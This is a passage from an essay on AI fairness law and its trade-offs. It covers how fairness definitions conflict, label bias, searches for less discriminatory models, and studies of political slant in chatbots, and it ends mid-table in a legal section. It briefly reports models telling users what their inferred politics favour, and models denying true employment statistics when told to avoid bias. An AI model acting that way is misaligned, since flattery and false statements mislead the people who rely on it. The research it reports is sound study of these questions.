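No developer has publicly attributed any of these changes to an anti-discrimination law. Google said it tuned its image generator because its users are varied, and Raghavan mentioned no legal duty in his account. Academic researchers ran most of the experiments with prompts and internal edits. Karvonen and Marks wrote the reminder of discrimination law that they tested, and no regulator required it.

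The results also fit poorly with a legal cause. American law protects disabled people and workers over 40 as well as women and Black people, yet post-training increased the gaps against disabled and older candidates. A developer that tuned its model to avoid liability would have had reason to remove those gaps too. The ten models Bone and colleagues tested came from American, Chinese, French and Emirati developers, which work under different laws. The age penalty grew in all four American models, the French one and three of the four Chinese ones.

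The law could still have influenced developers. Title VII has applied to employers throughout, and a company that sells them models may want to protect them from lawsuits. Colorado's 2024 act could have affected developers' plans before it was due to take effect. Developers rarely publish the reasons for their post-training choices, so outsiders can see that a model changed but not why.

Officials can also press companies without passing a law. Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed sixteen technology companies for their communications with the Biden administration about limiting "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination", according to Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*. The subpoenas reflect Jordan's suspicions and don't establish that the administration pressured the companies.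 But records of this kind could settle more than another test of the models would, because they might show who asked for a change and how the developer responded.

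## Whether equal outcomes cost accuracy

In a December 2025 order published in the Federal Register, President Trump warned that Colorado's law might make AI models produce false results. The warning is partly right. If the share of qualified applicants really differs between two groups, even a perfect model will select them at different rates, and equalizing the rates means making some mistakes. But real models already make many mistakes, the records they learn from can be wrong, and some of the tasks they are given have no correct answer.

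### Three ways for results to be equal

Suppose an employer uses a model to choose whom to interview, and every applicant either can or can't do the job. Two groups of 1,000 people each apply. In the first group 500 are qualified, and in the second 300. The model selects 80% of the qualified people in each group, and 80% of the people it selects from each group are qualified.

In the first group, it selects 400 of the 500 qualified people. Those 400 are 80% of its selections, so it selects 500 people in all, 100 of them unqualified. In the second group, it selects 240 of the 300 qualified people and 60 unqualified people, for a total of 300.

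| Measure | What it counts | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of all applicants selected | 50% | 30% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | Share of qualified applicants selected | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of unqualified applicants selected | 20% | 8.6% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of selected applicants who are qualified | 80% | 80% |

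A model has equal selection rates if the first row matches across groups, equal error rates if both the second and third rows match, and equal predictive value if the last row matches. This model has only equal predictive value. Its selection ratio is 30 / 50, or 0.6, which fails the four-fifths rule of thumb. Unqualified people in the first group are also more than twice as likely to get an interview as unqualified people in the second.

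People care about these measures for different reasons. An employer wants the people it selects to be equally likely to be qualified whichever group they come from, which is equal predictive value. An applicant wants the same chance of being selected as an equally qualified person from the other group, which is closer to equal error rates. Someone who asks whether both groups get a fair share of the jobs compares selection rates.

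### Why the definitions conflict

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, a program that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings could be true, and that the first followed from the second when the groups reoffended at different rates.

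The proof only requires counting. In a group of *N* people, let *p* be the share who are qualified, known as the base rate.

1. The group has *pN* qualified people, and the model selects TPR × *pN* of them.
2. They make up a share PPV of everyone the model selects, so it selects TPR × *pN* / PPV people in total.
3. The rest of those selected are unqualified. There are TPR × *pN* × (1 − PPV) / PPV of them.
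4. Dividing by the number of unqualified people in the group, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for the first group of applicants and 0.3 / 0.7 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 8.6%, for the second. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless the model makes no false selections.

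In the data from Broward County, Florida, that Chouldechova used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value and true positive rate had been the same for both groups, this difference alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that give a probability instead of a yes or no. Such a model can meet three conditions at once only if both groups have the same share of qualified people or the model predicts perfectly. The first condition is calibration, which means that about 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 are qualified. The second is that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and the third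 is the same requirement for unqualified people.

In a calibrated model, a group's average score equals its base rate, *p*. If qualified people in the group average *y* and unqualified people average *x*, then *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, or *p*(1 − *y*) = (1 − *p*)*x*. Two groups with different values of *p* can share the same *x* and *y* only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, meaning the model is never wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

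These theorems show that an imperfect model will fail at least one reasonable test of equality whenever base rates differ, however carefully its developer built it. They do not prove that fairness reduces accuracy, though they are sometimes taken that way. The conflict between tests is a problem when a law does not specify which measure counts. Colorado's 2024 act did not, so a developer could have equalised predictive value and still faced a complaint about selection rates.

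### What closing the gap costs

Selection gaps large enough to matter in law are common. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4 million real job applications that one vendor's algorithms had screened. About 26% of the applications from Black candidates, and 15% of those from Asian candidates, went to positions where the algorithm had an adverse impact on their group by American standards. These figures don't show how much of the gap came from errors and how much from differences in qualifications.

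In the example, the employer needs to select 400 people from the second group to raise the ratio to 0.8. Suppose it picks 100 more at random from the 700 it had rejected. Only 60 of those 700 are qualified, so about nine of the extra 100 will be. The second group's predictive value falls from 80% to about 62%, and the share of correct decisions across both groups falls from 84% to 80%. Picking more carefully would help, but even if the employer found all 60, predictive value would be 75%, because the group has only 300 qualified people to fill 400 places.

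The employer could instead randomly cut the first group's selections from 500 to 375. That would also give a ratio of 0.8 and keep predictive value at 80%, but 100 qualified people would lose interviews.

This is the strongest case for the critics, because the loss is real and no mistake in the original model caused it. However, the loss is in the quality of the employer's decisions, since the model could keep giving the same estimate of each applicant's ability while the employer applied a lower cut-off to the second group. The model's output becomes false only if someone changes the estimates, for example by making the model describe the 100 extra people as qualified.

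Title VII forbids separate cut-offs by race or sex, so an employer set on equal selection rates may be tempted to alter the scores instead, which is also unlawful but harder to detect.

A perfect model would still produce a ratio of 0.6, because it would select all 500 qualified people from the first group and all 300 from the second. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) makes the general point that perfect accuracy leaves a gap in selection rates equal to the difference in base rates. It also proves that the conflict between accuracy and equal outcomes begins only above a certain level of accuracy.

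In the example, an employer who knew exactly who was qualified could equalize selection rates by selecting all 800 qualified people and 200 unqualified people from the second group, for 500 from each group. That would be 200 mistakes in 2,000 decisions, or 90% accuracy, compared with the model's 84%. Equal selection rates therefore force a loss of accuracy only on a model that is right more than 90% of the time. For a less accurate model, some other set of decisions would be more equal and at least as accurate.

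But the employer doesn't know who is qualified, which is why it uses a model. Laufer and colleagues warn that a fairer set of decisions may exist mathematically even if no reasonable model can produce it. Their theorem refutes the claim that a trade-off is always unavoidable, but it doesn't give an employer a way to avoid one.

### When the record is wrong

So far, the example has assumed that the employer's record of who is qualified is correct. Suppose instead that the record comes from past managers' ratings, and the managers marked 200 qualified people in the second group as unqualified. The second group then has 500 qualified people, the same number as the first. Suppose also that the model selected 40 of those 200 and rejected the other 160.

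The model matches the record for about 880 of the 1,000 people in the second group but is actually right about only 760. A model that worked as well for the second group as for the first would select 500 people and be right about 800. But it would match the faulty record for at most 800 people, so it would look less accurate than the model it replaced. An employer relying on the record would conclude that equality had reduced accuracy, even though accuracy had increased.

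*How to be fair?* (2024) calls the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy false because researchers often measure both against data they assume to be biased. The paper reports that controlled experiments with both biased and unbiased labels support this.

Missing examples can do as much damage as wrong labels. Suppose 900 people in a disadvantaged group look promising, and 600 of them would do well in the job. If two thirds of those 600 are missing from the training data, perhaps because nobody hired them, the data contain 200 successes and 300 failures. A model trained only to minimise errors on these data will learn to reject all 900.

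Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, studied both kinds of flaw and found that a fairness rule can correct for them. The rule requires the model to select the same share of people recorded as qualified in each group, which prevents it from rejecting an entire group. Under certain conditions, the model that is most accurate on the biased data while obeying this rule is also the most accurate on the true data. Requiring the model to select the same share of everyone in each group works in a narrower range of cases.

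The conditions are demanding. The two groups must have equal base rates, the model's unavoidable errors must be spread evenly, the labels can't be too noisy, and the advantaged group must be large enough. People often disagree about whether base rates are equal, and the data can't settle the question if their accuracy is in doubt. Blum and Stangl defend the assumption for some crimes, citing evidence that groups commit them at similar rates but are arrested at very different rates. If so, a tool that predicts future arrests may overstate the difference in offending.

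*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) supports the theory with three real datasets on credit and income. It reports that when the training data were biased, a fairness rule sometimes increased the company's expected gains. So a lender that cares only about profit could have a reason to adopt such a rule, if it knew how its records were biased.

The clearest real case is the health-care algorithm that used past spending to estimate how ill patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues found that correcting its bias would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, as *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports. Predicting a more direct measure of medical need improved both accuracy and equity, according to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. However, the findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre,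 as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes.

### How often a fairer model is just as accurate

An employer with good records may still be using a worse test than it needs to. In the original example, the model rejected 60 qualified people in the second group. Suppose it rejected 30 of them for gaps in their work history that have nothing to do with the job. If the employer drops the gap penalty and nothing else changes, the model selects 330 people from the second group, 270 of them qualified. Predictive value rises from 80% to about 82%, and the ratio rises from 0.6 to 0.66. The change doesn't reduce accuracy, but the ratio still fails the four-fifths rule.

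Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that a less discriminatory model with similar accuracy almost always exists. Two models that are each right 84% of the time can be wrong about different people, and one may make more of its errors about a particular group. Developers' choices, such as which data to include and how to fill in missing values, lead to different models with similar accuracy. The paper's example is Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers. After a fairly limited search, an independent monitor found a version of Upstart's model with less disparate impact and comparable performance.

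Even when a fairer model exists, it may be only slightly fairer. The same paper acknowledges that there is little room to improve a model with few errors and a large gap between groups, and that searching for a fairer one costs money. Experiments on public data give some idea of how large the gains are.

Laufer and colleagues used a simple search. They retrained a model up to 100 times with small random changes, chose the version with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of data, and checked it on another. On census data about who earns more than $50,000, the search reduced the gap by between 0.6 and 4.5 percentage points. Random forest models also became better at their task, while logistic regression models became worse. On a smaller set of German credit records, where the gap was already tiny, the search did not reliably reduce it.

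The model that looked fairest in the search often wasn't the fairest on new data. A company that searches in good faith will therefore sometimes reject a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory than the one it chose. Laufer and colleagues conclude that punishing companies for this may be a mistake.

In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) studied how long a company should keep searching for a less discriminatory model. They retrained about 4 million models on three public datasets covering income, employment and mortgages. The most and least equal versions of a model often differed by about 20% in their selection gaps, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. In the worst case, choosing the most equal version might reduce accuracy by about 5%. After some 60 versions, each further attempt improved results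 by only hundredths of a percent.

These models learned from fewer than 3,000 records and cost a small fraction of a cent each to train. Lenders often use hundreds of thousands of records or more, and Hays and colleagues expect versions trained on that much data to differ less. Both sets of experiments also used conventional prediction models rather than large language models. An employer could compare 60 prompts for a large language model, or a few fine-tuned versions, in the same way, but would not retrain the model 60 times to improve a hiring tool.

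Lenders have been doing such searches the longest. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors for *The Fair Lending Model*. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest one whose performance was within 1% or 2% of the best. Most removed one variable at a time and retrained the model, a method several engineers considered too weak for modern models. Some companies accepted no loss of performance. One interviewee asked why a lender would let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% as it aged before retraining it, yet refuse a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

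The interviews also show that legal pressure changes what companies do. One lender's lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". This supports part of xAI's argument, because these companies test and sometimes replace models to meet regulators' expectations. But they usually look for alternatives that lose little or no accuracy, and many searches end with a document justifying the original model. The pressure has weakened since the interviews, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate-impact liability from its main lending regulation.

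This evidence suggests that a developer that searches for alternative models can often narrow the gap in outcomes between groups with little or no loss of accuracy, but shouldn't expect the gap to close if the groups' base rates really differ.

### Identical résumés and useful information

Equal treatment, as distinct from equal results, need not reduce accuracy. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes changed its answer when only the applicant's name changed. If the question is whether the applicant can do the job, and a name has no bearing on that, the correct answer is the same for both versions of the application, so one of the model's two answers was wrong. Removing the name's influence removes a source of error, though a clumsy method could still lower accuracy, for instance by settling on the wrong answer in most pairs or damaging the model's other abilities.

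This reasoning holds only if a person's group adds no information beyond what is in the application. Kleinberg and colleagues make the same assumption in their model, where two people with the same recorded features are equally likely to be qualified regardless of group. When the assumption is false, ignoring group can make predictions less accurate.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case. It examines 79,251 personal loans from an American online lending platform whose model did not use race or sex. If a lender sets interest rates that match each borrower's risk, loans to every group should earn about the same return. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, while those to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8%.

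The researchers traced these differences partly to errors in predicted risk. The platform kept its risk scores secret, so they trained their own model on the same information. It overestimated the risk of lending to women, who were therefore paying too much for their loans, and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. Adding race and sex to the model corrected the errors, but a lender that did so would break fair-lending law.

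This is good evidence that an anti-discrimination rule can make a model's predictions less accurate. But that rule is the ban on treating people differently by race or sex, which most critics of disparate-impact liability support. The law accepts some loss of accuracy so that lenders don't charge a person more because of their group. The study covers only one platform and relies on estimates of each borrower's race and sex, based partly on names.

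### Predictions, ratings and recommendations

If a loan model gives a group of borrowers a 10% chance of defaulting, the lender can check the prediction by waiting to see whether about one in ten of them defaults. If a developer lowers the figure to 5% to get more people from one group approved, the prediction is false, and the lender will eventually find that more than 5% of those borrowers default.

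Much of what a language model produces can't be checked like this. When a model scores a résumé 7 out of 10, the score has no correct value unless the developer says what it predicts, such as the applicant's performance review after a year. Without such a definition, raising the score to 8 makes it more generous but no less accurate. The model can still be inconsistent, for example if it gives the same résumé a 7 under one name and an 8 under another.

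A recommendation also depends on what the user wants. An employer that needs someone to start tomorrow and one that wants a future manager may be right to choose different people from the same list. The FTC nevertheless treats a model's "best" output as a standard that companies can fall short of. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), ZwillGen's critique of that idea, describes asking three chatbots for the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three chose Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford, and no record could show which choice was wrong.

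The claim that correcting for bias makes a model's results false is easiest to test when the model predicts an event or states a fact. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, for example, instructing models to avoid bias led them to deny true employment statistics.

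## Political slant and whether fairness training produces it

xAI's argument against Colorado's 2024 law ends with a prediction that a model changed to avoid discrimination will express different political views. Most studies of chat models do report a lean to the left, though its size depends heavily on the test. Its causes are less clear. No published experiment appears to have changed only how a model treats demographic groups and then measured its politics.

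### Questionnaires with forced answers

The most common way to measure slant is to give a model a political quiz written for people. The Political Compass Test, for example, has 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no way to abstain. A formula turns the answers into an economic score from left to right and a social score from libertarian to authoritarian. Chat models usually score as left-wing and libertarian.

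Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, objected that people rarely ask chatbots survey questions. Most earlier researchers had forced models to pick one of the Political Compass Test's four options. When the team let models answer freely, the answers changed substantively. They also changed depending on how the team forced models to choose and how it worded the statements.

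Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the test to eight models under 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other conditions. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the conditions moved their scores considerably. The researchers also worked out the test's secret scoring formula by submitting 372 random sets of answers to its website. Only 18 statements affect the economic score, so a few answers can shift it a long way. A model that answered at random landed in the centre once the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, so a centrist score can mean that the model ignored the questions.

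Models' political answers also depend on who appears to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the 500 survey questions that most divide Democrats from Republicans. When the prompt gave no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", that share fell to between 14% and 43%. Introducing the user as a progressive Democrat raised it less, to between 85% and 93%.

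Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer an unidentified user wanted to hear, and the models picked the one Democrats prefer 75% of the time. Part of the measured lean may therefore come from a tendency to agree with whoever the models assume is asking. Post-training can strengthen this tendency because human raters tend to reward agreement. But a user who states no political identity still gets the left-leaning answers.

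Models' answers can lean differently on concrete questions than on abstract ones. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), the 66 models' answers to a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire most closely matched the positions of the Social Democrats and the Greens. On real referendum questions, their answers most closely matched those of the Centre party and the liberal FDP. A model's answers may favor a broad aim such as protecting the environment but oppose a particular measure once the question includes its costs.

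The comparison group also affects the result. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with American legislators, Supreme Court justices and voters by giving the models the same bills, cases and survey questions. Compared with the legislators, the models looked moderate on the main scale that separates the parties. On the voters' survey, every model fell on the Democratic side. About half of the models' positions on individual issues were to the left of the average strong Democrat, and about 3% were to the right of the average strong Republican. xAI's Grok models were the most conservative on average.

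### Ratings by users of both parties

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall collected 180,126 assessments from 10,007 Americans of answers by 24 models on 30 political topics, according to their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as significantly left-leaning. On 18 of the 30 questions, they thought nearly every model's answer leaned left, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that they rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. When the researchers told models to be neutral, users noticed less slant, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using them.

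Ratings can capture tone and emphasis, which a quiz misses. But they cannot separate slant from accuracy, because a rater may call a correct but unwelcome fact biased. Agreement between raters from both parties makes that explanation of the result less likely. Raters can also miss an omission if neither side knows what the model left out.

### Opposite requests on the same topic

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that used 1,350 pairs of opposing prompts, such as requests to defend Democratic and Republican health policy. The pairs covered 150 topics, and the tasks included essays, stories, jokes and analyses of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. The main measure, even-handedness, was whether the model engaged with both requests in similar depth and with equally strong evidence.

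| Model | Even-handedness | Developer's system prompt included |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic designed the test, trained Claude to be even-handed and used Claude as the grader. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the answers, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, so the choice of grader probably had little effect. The system prompts are a bigger problem for the comparison, because Claude had one instructing it to be balanced and GPT-5 had none.

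A model can score high for even-handedness and still have a political lean. It can write equally good essays for both sides on request but favour one side when a user asks an open question. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest even-handedness score, yet it came closest to the centre of the Political Compass among the six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) took a different approach. Its test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, from an angry liberal one to an angry conservative one. A GPT-5 model gave each answer a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, by looking for five faults:

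- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's view with charged language
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side of a legitimate dispute
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Emotionally charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The overall score measures only how serious the faults are, so it cannot show whether a model leans left.

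OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is hard to interpret because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 200 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones. Federal agencies can ask vendors for bias-test results under memo M-26-04, but an agency could not compare OpenAI's score with Anthropic's because the two companies' tests measure different things.

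### Results from 2026

Tests of newer models still give conflicting results, largely because they set different tasks. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reported on a Washington Post test that limited answers to 30 words. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro included both sides more than 90% of the time, according to AInauten's summary of the same title. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only the left-leaning side in 43% of its answers and both sides in 57%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its one-sided answers still leaned left more often than right. The word limit leaves little room for a second view, though Gemini's results show that models could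 include one.

Grok looked very different in October, when the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in American elections. Convovo told both models to name one candidate and not to hedge, and both could search the web. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *AI也有政黨傾向？* that each model answered three times for each of 479 races, or 1,437 times in all. GPT-6.1 Sol named a major-party candidate 1,111 times, and 97% of those were Democrats. Grok 4.7 named one 1,038 times, and 92% of those were Republicans. The percentages leave out 313 refusals by GPT-6.1 Sol and 375 by Grok.

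The websites the models found may have contributed. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). In a later test, Convovo turned off search and listed the candidates with their parties. Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 43. Because Convovo changed both the search setting and the prompt, the comparison cannot show which change caused the refusals. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the same question.

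Longer writing tasks produced more moderate results. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study that gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 Swedish political issues and classified about 148,000 texts. The models often landed near the middle of Swedish politics, and GPT's texts were mostly neutral. Grok differed significantly from the others on migration, crime and gender. The middle of Swedish politics may not match the American middle, so these results don't contradict the American ones.

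In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had Claude, Gemini and Mistral chatbots score the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions on a scale from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. The average score was +2.65 for actions under Obama, +2.04 under Biden, −0.67 in Trump's first term and −2.95 in his second. Two different chatbots gave the same action opposite signs only about 4% of the time. This consistency makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't prove slant. Vasilyev chose the actions with help from Claude. A fair judge would also give one president lower scores if that president's actions on the list had done more harm, and nobody has a set of correct scores to check against.

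### Before and after post-training

If fairness training makes models lean left, the lean should grow during post-training. Aldahoul and colleagues compared pretrained and post-trained versions of three models on questions from two national surveys. On the scale for the 2022 survey, strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4. The table shows how far left each model moved.

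| Model | 2022 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 point | 1.6 points |

The pretrained versions were mostly near the centre, and the post-trained ones all ended up close to strong Democrats. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also found a significant shift to the left in three families of open-weight models.

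Pretrained models follow instructions poorly, however, which also complicated the hiring comparisons. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) warns that their incoherent answers could hide an existing political lean. Ceron and colleagues found that the pretrained version of Olmo 3 leaned the same way as the post-trained versions, but less strongly. Noise is unlikely to explain the whole shift that Aldahoul and colleagues found, because their three pretrained models gave mostly the same answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

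Post-training does not move every answer to the left. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) found that it had small or moderate effects on most questions and reversed the direction of the lean on a few.

Post-training can make a model's free text more balanced. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) had a small Llama model complete 84 sentence openings before and after post-training. The pretrained version continued "Medicare for All would" with an attack on Democrats, and "Abortion access in America should be" with a case for abortion rights. The post-trained version described the Medicare proposal neutrally and listed arguments on both sides of the abortion debate. Tam suggests that the left lean in other studies may come from forced-choice questions, which rule out a balanced answer. But users in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study saw a left lean in written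 answers too, so the question format cannot explain all of it.

Tam also used tweets by members of Congress to find the direction in the model's activations that separates Republican from Democratic text. After post-training, the prompts varied less than a quarter as much along that direction, but it was still there. Tam warns that signs of a user's party could make the model produce partisan text again, which fits the swings that Törnberg and Schimmel measured.

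### Source text, raters and company policy

Even if post-training moves models to the left, training to treat groups fairly may not be the reason. Developers also choose example answers, collect ratings, reward truthfulness and set rules for political topics.

The example answers can contain political opinions. Of the datasets Ceron and colleagues sampled, the example answers for Olmo 3 leaned furthest left, although under 3% of them leaned left or right. That study found only a correlation between training text and models' positions, but fine-tuning experiments show that training text can cause a lean. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to be right-wing moved right on four political tests.

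Human raters are another possible source of political slant. Many developers use their ratings to train a reward model, which scores the language model's answers during post-training. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* that existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences leaned left. The raters may have preferred left-leaning answers, or rated answers the way they thought their employer wanted. A developer could test this by collecting new ratings from equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and training a second reward model on them.

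Grok's results suggest that company policy affects a chatbot's political slant. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. Companies can also aim for balance, as Anthropic has since early 2024 by training Claude on traits such as answering in a way that nobody could identify as conservative or liberal. But a model may not match its company's stated aim. The right-wing platform Gab says it built its model Arya on conservative principles, yet in the Washington Post's test Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. The Decoder suggests that Grok's remaining left-leaning answers come from training on the same data as other chatbots, or even on their outputs.

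### When the parties disagree about facts

Some of the lean may come from training models to be truthful. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models on several popular datasets of true and false statements and found that they tended to lean left as well. The models are now old, but the experiment did not depend on demographic mitigation.

One explanation is that the parties disagree about some facts. A model that accepts the scientific consensus on climate change will look left-leaning on a quiz that treats the consensus as a left-wing opinion, and making its answer more balanced would make it less accurate. Another possibility is that true statements in the datasets differed from false ones in style or subject, and the reward models learned to favour the style and subjects of the true statements as well as their truth. Truthfulness cannot explain a lean on questions that have no factual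 answer, such as whether abortion is wrong.

### The argument that fairness must lean left

Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that training for fairness produces a political lean. Developers train models to avoid harm, treat people fairly and tell the truth. Hagendorff says that avoiding harm and being fair are central to left-wing morality, while conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity, which developers don't train for. Truthfulness adds to the lean when models reject false claims that are more common on the far right. Hagendorff considers the result desirable, but the argument supports xAI's prediction that making a model fairer will also change its politics.

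Hagendorff offers no experiment, and "fairness" in this argument covers several aims. Conservatives who oppose affirmative action can still want a model to give the same answer to résumés that differ only in the name. Training a model to do that doesn't have to teach it anything about affirmative action. The claim that a political lean is inevitable also looks too strong. Google trains Gemini to avoid harmful answers, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always gave both sides.

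If fairness training were the main cause, the lean should be greatest on questions about race and sex. The evidence is mixed. In the votes on bills, Aldahoul and colleagues found models more liberal on civil rights and social justice than most Democratic members of Congress. In the survey questions, the lean was concentrated on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare, which have little to do with discrimination in hiring or lending. But that survey had no separate category for discrimination, so it cannot show on which subjects the models lean most overall.

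### The missing experiment

Several researchers have changed how a model treats one group and then looked for side effects on other groups. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* reduced gender bias in models from Mistral, Meta and Alibaba and then retested them on nine sensitive traits. The side effects can be harmful, as in the tests by Chand and colleagues, or helpful. In *Debias It Yourself* (2026), training a Llama model to reduce gender bias also reduced other kinds of bias that the training had not covered. None of these studies tested whether reducing bias also changes a model's answers to political questions, such as those about taxes or abortion.

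A direct test would keep everything the same except the fairness training:

1. Start with a pretrained model whose post-training data are public, such as Olmo 3. Wang, Shen and Thaler have already identified which of its safety examples concern race, gender or disability.
2. Remove those examples and post-train three versions of the model. Add pairs of job and loan applications with matching answers to the first, arguments for the equal standing of different groups to the second, and the same number of examples about cooking to the third.
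3. Repeat each version several times, because chance alone makes training runs differ.
4. Use matched-pair tests to check that the first version treats applicants more equally than the cooking version.
5. Ask every version open political questions, paired prompts and concrete policy questions. Have Democrats and Republicans rate the answers without knowing which version wrote them, and score factual questions separately for accuracy.

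The effect of fairness training is the average slant of the version trained on applications minus the average slant of the version trained on cooking. Suppose raters find a left lean in 60% of the cooking version's answers and 61% of the application version's. If repeated runs of the same version typically differ by two points, that gap could easily be chance. A ten-point gap would support xAI's prediction.

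If only the version trained on arguments about equality moved left, developers could make a model's hiring decisions fairer without changing its politics by training it on applications alone. If the version trained on applications also moved left, critics would have evidence that training a model to make fairer decisions can change its political answers. Researchers could then run the same test on methods that don't change the weights, such as a system prompt or an internal edit.

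## Whether a model's output is speech or conduct

Even a clear result from that experiment would not decide whether a state may make developers reduce bias. Under the US Constitution, much depends on whether the state is regulating speech or conduct. A state can forbid a landlord to turn away Black tenants, which is conduct, but the First Amendment protects the landlord's right to publish an article attacking the ban, which is speech.

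Courts examine some laws much more closely than others, and the test they choose often decides the case.

| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Ordinary rules on conduct | The rule reasonably serves a legitimate aim |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Most limits on commercial speech, and conduct rules that happen to burden expression | The rule serves an important aim without restricting much more speech than it needs to |
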